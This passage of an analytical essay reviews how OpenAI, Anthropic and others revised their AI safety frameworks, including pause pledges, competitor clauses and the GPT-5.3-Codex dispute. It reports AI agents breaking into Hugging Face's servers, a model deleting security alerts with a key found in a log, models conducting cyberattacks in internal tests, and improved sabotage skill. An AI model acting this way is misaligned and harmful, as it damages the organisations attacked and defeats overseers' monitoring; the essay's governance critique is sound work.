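Some of these changes are improvements. OpenAI used to decide whether safeguards worked by repeating its ability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it now calls a "flawed approach". A model that refuses to answer a tester may still answer someone who spends a week trying to trick it, so assessing each safeguard directly makes more sense. OpenAI also lowered one threshold for the critical level in cybersecurity. In 2023, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, doing so in many well-defended critical systems has been enough.

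The new release condition is harder to check from outside. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized a risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and may decide without the group, as they could under the first version. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new text, calls it better structured and welcomes its attention to misbehaving models, but concludes that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

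The clearest weakening is that OpenAI dropped persuasion, the area in which GPT-4o had received its highest rating, from its list of risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It argues that the risk does not meet the new criteria, which include harm that is severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that many of the solutions lie with society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. In 2023 the company had defined critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and had called it a weapon for controlling nation-states. If that was a fair description, it's hard to see why the harm would not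 be severe.

The change to autonomy received less attention and may matter more. Under the 2023 version, a model was critical if it could get past existing security to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or survive and multiply on the internet with little human help. OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk before developing the model further. In 2025 it made self-replication a "research category", which it studies but does not use to block a model. If a model shows the ability, OpenAI plans to make self-replication a tracked category again. The company said its account of how the harm would occur was not mature enough, and a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use. Its cybersecurity category would also catch some of these models, because escaping usually takes hacking. Still, a model might now cross the 2023 threshold without triggering a halt until OpenAI amends its policy.

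OpenAI had a better reason for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and the material for a bomb is very hard to get.

OpenAI also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, in the same month that the *Financial Times* reported it had not been keeping that promise. The 2025 text calls for testing a version that rarely refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI releases the weights. That is defensible for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but it also meant that the company no longer had to do the testing the newspaper had found it was not doing.

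The first version of OpenAI's framework gave the daily work to a Preparedness team that reported to the leadership and the board every month. The second version mentions neither the team nor the reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

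OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming agents, on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). This was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The model had met OpenAI's warning levels on all three of its hacking tests, and it succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor.

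A High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to guard the model's weights more closely and prevent customers from misusing the model. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The misalignment requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use by OpenAI's own staff, because a model skilled at hacking could disable the systems inside the company's network that monitor for every other danger.

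OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this could not prevent harm in the way its framework would require for internal use. It argued that the framework did not require such safeguards in this case. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

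The Midas Project, the watchdog that had questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance". The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

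The critics found the text clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, one side in the dispute, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

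The framework mostly supports the critics. Its table of risks lists dangers in one column and safeguards in another. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the danger column, where they help explain why a hacking model might be dangerous. For large-scale internal use, the safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no exception.

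Two other passages make OpenAI's reading harder to defend. An appendix lists ways the company can show that a model's misalignment risk is under control, and the first is to show by testing that the model cannot act autonomously. So a lack of autonomy was one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI had to demonstrate it. Under long-range autonomy, the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to autonomous models, it would have added almost nothing to the long-range autonomy rule.

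OpenAI may nevertheless be telling the truth about what it meant, because the danger column lists no other reason for the misalignment safeguards. But outsiders can hold OpenAI only to the text it published.

It was also far from certain that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular.

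Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived its users but was considerably better at sabotage than earlier ones. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI was making that kind of argument. It also applied two standards of proof, treating the model as dangerously capable at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

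Nobody has linked GPT-5.3-Codex to an internal disaster, and critics learned of the problem because OpenAI disclosed it in its own system card. But OpenAI reinterpreted the rule the first time it became inconvenient. Nolan describes the release as part of OpenAI's effort to win back its lead in AI coding from competitors such as Anthropic.

California's attorney general could have settled the matter, but the office would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating. It said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws.

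A similar dispute might now fall outside the law. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires (OpenAI, 2026). The company says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Abandoning one of those practices would presumably break a promise without violating SB 53.

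### What OpenAI halted at the Critical level

The argument about autonomy returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models involved "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later said that the protections it used for customers would have prevented the attack. If so, the weak point was the protections inside the company, which were also the subject of the February dispute, although a test run may not count as "internal deployment".

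Johnston, Calvin and others also thought the models might have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that the Hugging Face attack might not have included the most severe kind. The other route is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That sounds closer to what happened, but whether it applies depends on how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating. It has since said that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was only High.

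A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take control of the computer running it.

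OpenAI did stop a good deal of work:

- After the Hugging Face attack it paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- On 7 August it paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.
- It held back its largest planned training run of this kind, for a later version of Astra, until 28 August.

This was not a complete halt, because smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the word "until" is read. The 2025 framework described security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to specify the missing standard before it could go on. If the controls it introduced on 7 August count as that standard, it could continue any work that met them. A stricter reader would expect OpenAI to halt first and to publish the standard. Even so, these pauses burdened OpenAI more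 than any other step described so far. The company wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later it rated Astra by the existing thresholds. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from the research stage to public release.

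### The competitor clause

The most contested addition to OpenAI's framework in April 2025 lets the company relax its own rules because of what another company does. OpenAI summarized the provision in its announcement, writing that if another leading developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line soon afterward.

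The framework itself is stricter than the short version. The trigger is that another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability in one of the tracked categories, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in that category only if it:

1. judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
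2. publicly acknowledges the change;
3. keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone and limits what its own caution can achieve. Suppose a rival offers a model that will help anyone make a nerve agent. If OpenAI's model refuses, a would-be poisoner will use the rival's, and OpenAI's refusals will mostly inconvenience legitimate chemists. This reasoning is sound for misuse, as long as the two models are about equally capable and equally easy to get.

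This reasoning works badly for misalignment, because a rival's poorly controlled model does not make it any less harmful for OpenAI's own model to escape, and two escaped models are worse than one. The first condition should therefore prevent OpenAI from using the clause to relax its safeguards against misalignment, but only OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

Rivals' weak safeguards could also affect a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. This is part of the ordinary review, and OpenAI does not have to announce anything.

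### What Google DeepMind and Meta changed

The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. It added that some had made the pledges depend on competitors, and its reviewers described a "moving goalpost".

The two texts only partly support this for OpenAI, which did not void its pledge. The rewritten framework keeps the promise to halt at the Critical level, in plainer words than before, and OpenAI later acted on it to some extent. The company weakened the pledge indirectly, by reducing the number of abilities that could trigger a halt and by adding the clause about rivals.

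The institute recommended that Google DeepMind "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". It also found it unclear which body at Google could halt a release without the agreement of its executives, and a promise to pause is worth little if nobody is responsible for keeping it. But it credited Google with extending its framework to misalignment, internal use of models, and manipulation, which is much like the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped.

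The case against Meta is weaker. The institute includes it among the four companies but, unlike with Google, did not recommend that it restore a pause pledge. The panel asked Meta for measurable thresholds and an audit of its framework, and praised the added detail on how it identifies risks. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+. The summary of the index does not quote the old and new wording for either company, or identify which of the four companies cited competitors. Its finding on Meta is closer to an assertion than its finding on Google, which is a considered judgement by a panel of experts. Neither is as well documented as xAI's broken limit or OpenAI's reading of its own table.

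The companies' statements about a general pause also depend on what others do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, every such statement depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that all could verify.

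### How competitor clauses interact

A competitor clause might do little harm if only one company has it, but it becomes a problem when several do. Suppose four developers have safeguards that score 9, 8, 6 and 2 on a ten-point scale, and the first three have adopted OpenAI's clause. If the fourth releases a dangerous model, each of the others may drop to just above 2, say to 3. If all three do, the average falls from 6.25 to 2.75, although three of the four companies had been reasonably careful.

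OpenAI's third condition stops the fall there, because every company using the clause has to stay above the rival it cites. If the clauses allowed companies to match a rival, all four would end at 2, and a further cut by the fourth would lower the other three too.

The first condition should stop most of these cuts if each company applies it honestly. But each would assess only its own change. The first to relax its safeguards can argue that this adds little risk because a dangerous model is already available, and the second and third can argue the same with more justification. Together, the three changes may add a good deal of risk, because some people who would never have found the careless rival's model already use one of the others every day. The clause also doesn't require companies to restore their safeguards if the rival later improves.

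Gallagher argues that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". Competitor clauses would make that convergence official policy. A company that follows OpenAI's clause will always be able to say its hands are safer than those of its least careful rival, but the difference may become too small to matter much.

OpenAI could plausibly have used the clause soon after writing it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which had high virology scores, without a safety report. That same month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, its first model at the High level for biology, and still put its stronger biological safeguards in place.

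## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

OpenAI's competitor clause applies to particular safeguards. Anthropic had made a broader promise not to train or release a dangerous model at all until its own safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, and wrote at the time that no rival had yet created the situation it was worried about.

Someone who concedes that xAI and OpenAI have poor records can still point to Anthropic as a careful Western developer. It published the first safety framework and invited other companies to copy it. If any Western developer stays careful under commercial pressure, it should be Anthropic.

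### How the policy worked

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. "Scaling" means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it described the first, from September 2023, as a set of conditional commitments to apply stricter safeguards once models crossed capability thresholds. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet say what models several generations away would need.

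Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This was much stronger than a promise about releases alone because it also covered training, and nobody can steal a model that the company has not trained.

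Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had publicly called a model unsafe without certain protections would work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.

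This worked at least once, when a voluntary promise led Anthropic to take a costly precaution against an unproven danger. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) related to chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Other staff had to run them cheaply on every conversation, deal with customers whom the filters blocked by mistake, and get partner companies to install them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

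### The escape clause

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces how that exception grew. According to the paper, the 2023 text allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI would help with the defence.

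Under the second version, of October 2024, an ordinary competitor could release Anthropic from its promise, even without an emergency or a bad actor. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then also make the case to the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and the opening pages still stated the promise without conditions.

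METR's 2023 proposal had gone further, saying that a company using such a clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. That admission would be painful, which was some protection against using the clause lightly.

Anthropic also loosened smaller promises as its models approached them:

- In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had made its staff rush.
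- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models that needed the level below.
- In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed its own sophisticated employees from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only those working for a state.

Anthropic had a respectable reason for the May change. It argued that a would-be poisoner was more likely to get an unfiltered model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were able to steal one. But it weakened the standard in the same month it had to meet it. Karnofsky writes that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, and that covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

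Anthropic was more open about minor failures than most developers. Its RSP page (2026) lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

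| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Still binding; Anthropic will "maintain or improve" them |
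| Later safety levels | Named but largely undefined | Dropped; the industry should make a "strong argument" for safety instead |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, with a written case on misalignment risk due at the lower one | One threshold, at about the level of the old higher one; no such case promised |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models or safeguards | A Risk Report on all public models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

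The security change matters most for the argument about thieves. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks protection for model weights on a scale that ends at SL5. SL4 is roughly the level needed to stop theft by a state. Anthropic now lists SL4 only among the recommendations, and has committed instead to ambitious research projects on security. It pointed out that RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from the national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but SL4 is a lower standard, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet it even though it expects Chinese spies to want its models.

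The two remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking strong precautions, it will delay its own as needed to match those precautions.

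So Anthropic has promised to wait when it is far ahead or when everyone else is careful. It has made no such promise for a close race with at least one careless rival, where a promise would be hardest to keep.

The first of these promises is close to what Aschenbrenner hoped for, a leader that uses its lead to work on safety, and few companies have put such a promise in writing. But its condition will seldom be met. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

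Anthropic did not break the letter of the old policy, because it had reserved the right to amend it and published both versions. Nobody has shown that any of its models had reached a point where the old text required a pause, but they were getting close to the thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds, which required security against states, within two years.

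### Revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the following five months.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; Anthropic notes that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, may ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
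| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes some way towards the old promise by saying that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy does not require a pause. This describes the company's attitude but does not commit it to pausing, since it could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word.

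The May revision, version 3.3, lowered the damage threshold for weapons from "far beyond" that of COVID-19, as in version 3.0, to comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is a more exact test and perhaps a harder one to meet.

The July change to the research threshold was the most consequential. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. In July it decided that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if easy discoveries ran out and the natural pace fell by half, AI tools could double the speed of research, returning it to its earlier pace, without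 crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration.

### Whether the Risk Reports appeared

Anthropic has kept to its timetable. It published the first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February and the second by 15 August, a little under six months later.

According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the second report ran to 186 pages and covered two unreleased models, one of which Anthropic's staff were using heavily. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents, including one in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

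Anthropic also disclosed a gap in the safeguards it had kept as binding. Its classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). In the same report, the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The gap may not have broken the policy. Since 2024, the ASL-3 standard has allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full protections for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, and contractors might count as such. Still, these classifiers are the main achievement Anthropic claims for the RSP. The public learned of the gap because the new policy requires Anthropic to report departures from its described practices, which counts in favour of Risk Reports.

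METR, an outside body, has also checked part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason. That is near the doubling in Anthropic's definition, although the definition concerns AI abilities as a whole.

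On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of the RSP. Under the version 3 texts, crossing the research threshold triggers Anthropic's roadmap goals and, if the company has heavily redacted the Risk Report, an outside review. Crossing the threshold does not stop training unless one of the two conditions about rivals also holds.

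### Less careful developers would set the pace

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February because unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that the danger to society comes from all developers together, so one company's pause might not reduce it. If Anthropic stopped while others went on, it says, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer study safety or serve the public good.

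This is the safer-hands claim applied to one company instead of the West. The argument is that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, so the world is better off if Anthropic stays in front, and a promise that might make it fall behind is a bad one.

The argument can be sound, but it depends on a strong assumption about Anthropic's effect on its rivals. Suppose that Anthropic's next model would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, that its rivals' models would carry 4% between them, and that the two risks add up. A lasting pause by Anthropic would remove the 1%, so it would make the world less safe only if the rivals' share rose above 5%. Anthropic's presence would therefore have to be keeping the rivals' risk more than a fifth lower than it would otherwise be.

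Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and some companies have since installed similar classifiers. But Anthropic gained that influence by making demanding public commitments, and if rivals copied the promises, they may also copy the withdrawal. The company published no estimate of how much its presence lowers the risk from other developers, and a pause of a few months would hardly end its ability to do research.

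The reasoning is also somewhat circular. For two and a half years, the pause commitment was among the best reasons to believe that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. Anthropic then justified withdrawing it on the grounds that it was more careful. The argument is not fully circular, because there is other evidence of Anthropic's care, such as the ASL-3 safeguards, but withdrawing the promise weakened the premise.

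Other developers could make the same argument, OpenAI about xAI and xAI about a Chinese developer. It is most persuasive when models are most dangerous and rivals are closest, which is when a promise to stop would matter.

Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. In November Amodei estimated that American developers were a few months apart and that Chinese models were usually six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic stopped for three months, the companies most likely to pass it would be in California. Anthropic's argument therefore requires at least one leading Western developer to be less careful than Anthropic, and someone who accepts it can't also hold that Western developers as a group are the careful ones.

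### The pressure to find models harmless

Karnofsky says he would have wanted the change anyway, mainly because he thinks the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. At the higher thresholds, it would have required protection against theft by states. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so heavily that the effect would be similar. Everyone therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could severely damage the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

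This is credible, partly because it is awkward for a company's own policy lead to admit. It also fits the February note on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic judged the model to be below a threshold and conceded that the judgement was subjective.

Karnofsky adds that the evidence is seldom clear enough to justify the alarm a pause would imply. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite paying for a randomised trial, Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but still could not show that it was high. He expects the company to remain in that position for a long time and thinks governments would treat a pause during that time as a false alarm.

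Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty. Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, and the company no longer has to stop if that level is too high. This probably makes the reports more honest, and the August one contains several admissions that a company afraid of the consequences would have preferred to leave out. But Karnofsky has also acknowledged that the commercial pressure people feared would bend Anthropic's judgement was real. The same people will decide whether a risk is acceptable, under the same pressure, without a rule for when to stop.

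A rule with a smaller penalty might have worked better than either. Anthropic could have promised to pause for a fixed period, say two months, after crossing a threshold, while it looked for safeguards and outsiders checked its findings. It would then have had much less incentive to deny crossing the threshold than if the pause might last years. Williams and Freund suggest other modest promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain ability.

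### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The angriest critics care more about what people had been told than about the reasoning. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". When he complained that the company had broken a vaguer commitment not to push AI abilities forward, they had pointed to the RSP as the explicit one. Another commenter wrote that people had based career decisions on the promise. TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned "many previous commitments".

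Karnofsky accepts part of this. He says that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". But he says he had always regarded the first RSP as a draft, and that a voluntary pause was not among his main goals for such policies. He had also discussed escape clauses in his own earlier writing. In reply to the point about careers, he wrote that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

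He is right about his own record, and an otherwise critical commenter agreed that he had been consistent. Others who promoted the idea had presented it differently. *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation*, a 2023 essay by someone who had worked on refining these policies, valued Anthropic's partly for raising the chance of a pause. The first pages of the RSP gave readers good reason to agree. If the staff conversations took place as described, Anthropic gained trust, and probably recruits, from a promise that seemed unconditional, although a footnote made it conditional. OpenAI had benefited similarly from its pledge of computing power, but it has described that pledge as if nothing had changed, whereas Anthropic admitted its change and explained it at length.

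One commenter thought the financial interests deserved more attention. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and the company went public nine months after he defended the change. His arguments can be judged on their merits, but these interests are a reason to give little weight to his assurance that nobody at Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

### A separate document for California

Critics also object to how Anthropic complies with California's SB 53, which requires a published framework. By the time it rewrote the RSP, Anthropic was meeting this requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which the critics consider thinner than the RSP. Anthropic says in the RSP that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks and that the law has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

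Having two documents can be reasonable, because a text written for lawyers can be a poor guide for engineers. OpenAI did the same three months later. But at both companies, promises that appear only in the voluntary policy presumably fall outside the law. The pause commitment most needed a regulator to enforce it, since Anthropic's whole case for withdrawing it is that a company can't keep such a promise alone.

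By the same reasoning, Anthropic should want strong regulation more than almost anything else, as Williams and Freund pointed out in March. They thought it was doing less to get it than its own reasoning implied. It has done more since. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called in November for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and a limit on using AI models to build stronger successors. A month earlier, safety advocates had attacked a bill the company was circulating in Congress, saying it was too weak.

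### The defence from outside the company

Williams and Freund are the most useful defenders of version 3.0 because they began as critics. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because without the commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive as they studied the details.

They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to play down the added risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in exchange. They prefer the third, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. They were less worried than others about losing the promise, because they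 had never thought a pause likely.

That last point does little to help the safer-hands claim. If well-informed observers never expected the most careful Western developer to stop, its promise was weak evidence of care while it lasted. Their argument also depends on what Anthropic gave in exchange, and they note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

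The exchange has gone reasonably well so far. Anthropic promised to launch its security research projects and reported by April that it had. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic completed another goal on 6 October, almost three months early, which was to build a method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding when it set that goal, so it was not a token one, but Anthropic also judged the result itself.

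Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework four months later, but there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example, and OpenAI had rewritten its rules well before Anthropic did.

### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has held back twice since February, at some cost. In October 2026 Amodei replied on X to a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of nine safety decisions that he said had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes the largest. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which are very good at hacking, in February, the month it rewrote the RSP. Until June it gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks the delay lost Anthropic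 "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The estimate of the cost is his own, but few Western developers have kept a model this strong off the market for four months. Anthropic did so while facing the competition that, according to the RSP, made unconditional promises unwise. No RSP commitment required the delay, since Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped even the policy's passing references to cyber operations. However, Anthropic kept developing stronger models in the meantime, so it delayed a release but did not pause in the old policy's sense.

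The second decision, announced on 30 November, did affect training. Anthropic said it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "substantial", given how small the gaps between companies are. Critics had been putting heavy pressure on Anthropic, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut.

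Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, so investors did not punish the company. But one day's trading proves little about the long-term cost of a pause, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

Karnofsky had written in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. The six-week delay doesn't contradict him, since Anthropic chose it freely and it was far shorter than the years he feared. But it shows that Anthropic could manage a short pause, which makes it harder to see why the company could not have promised one.

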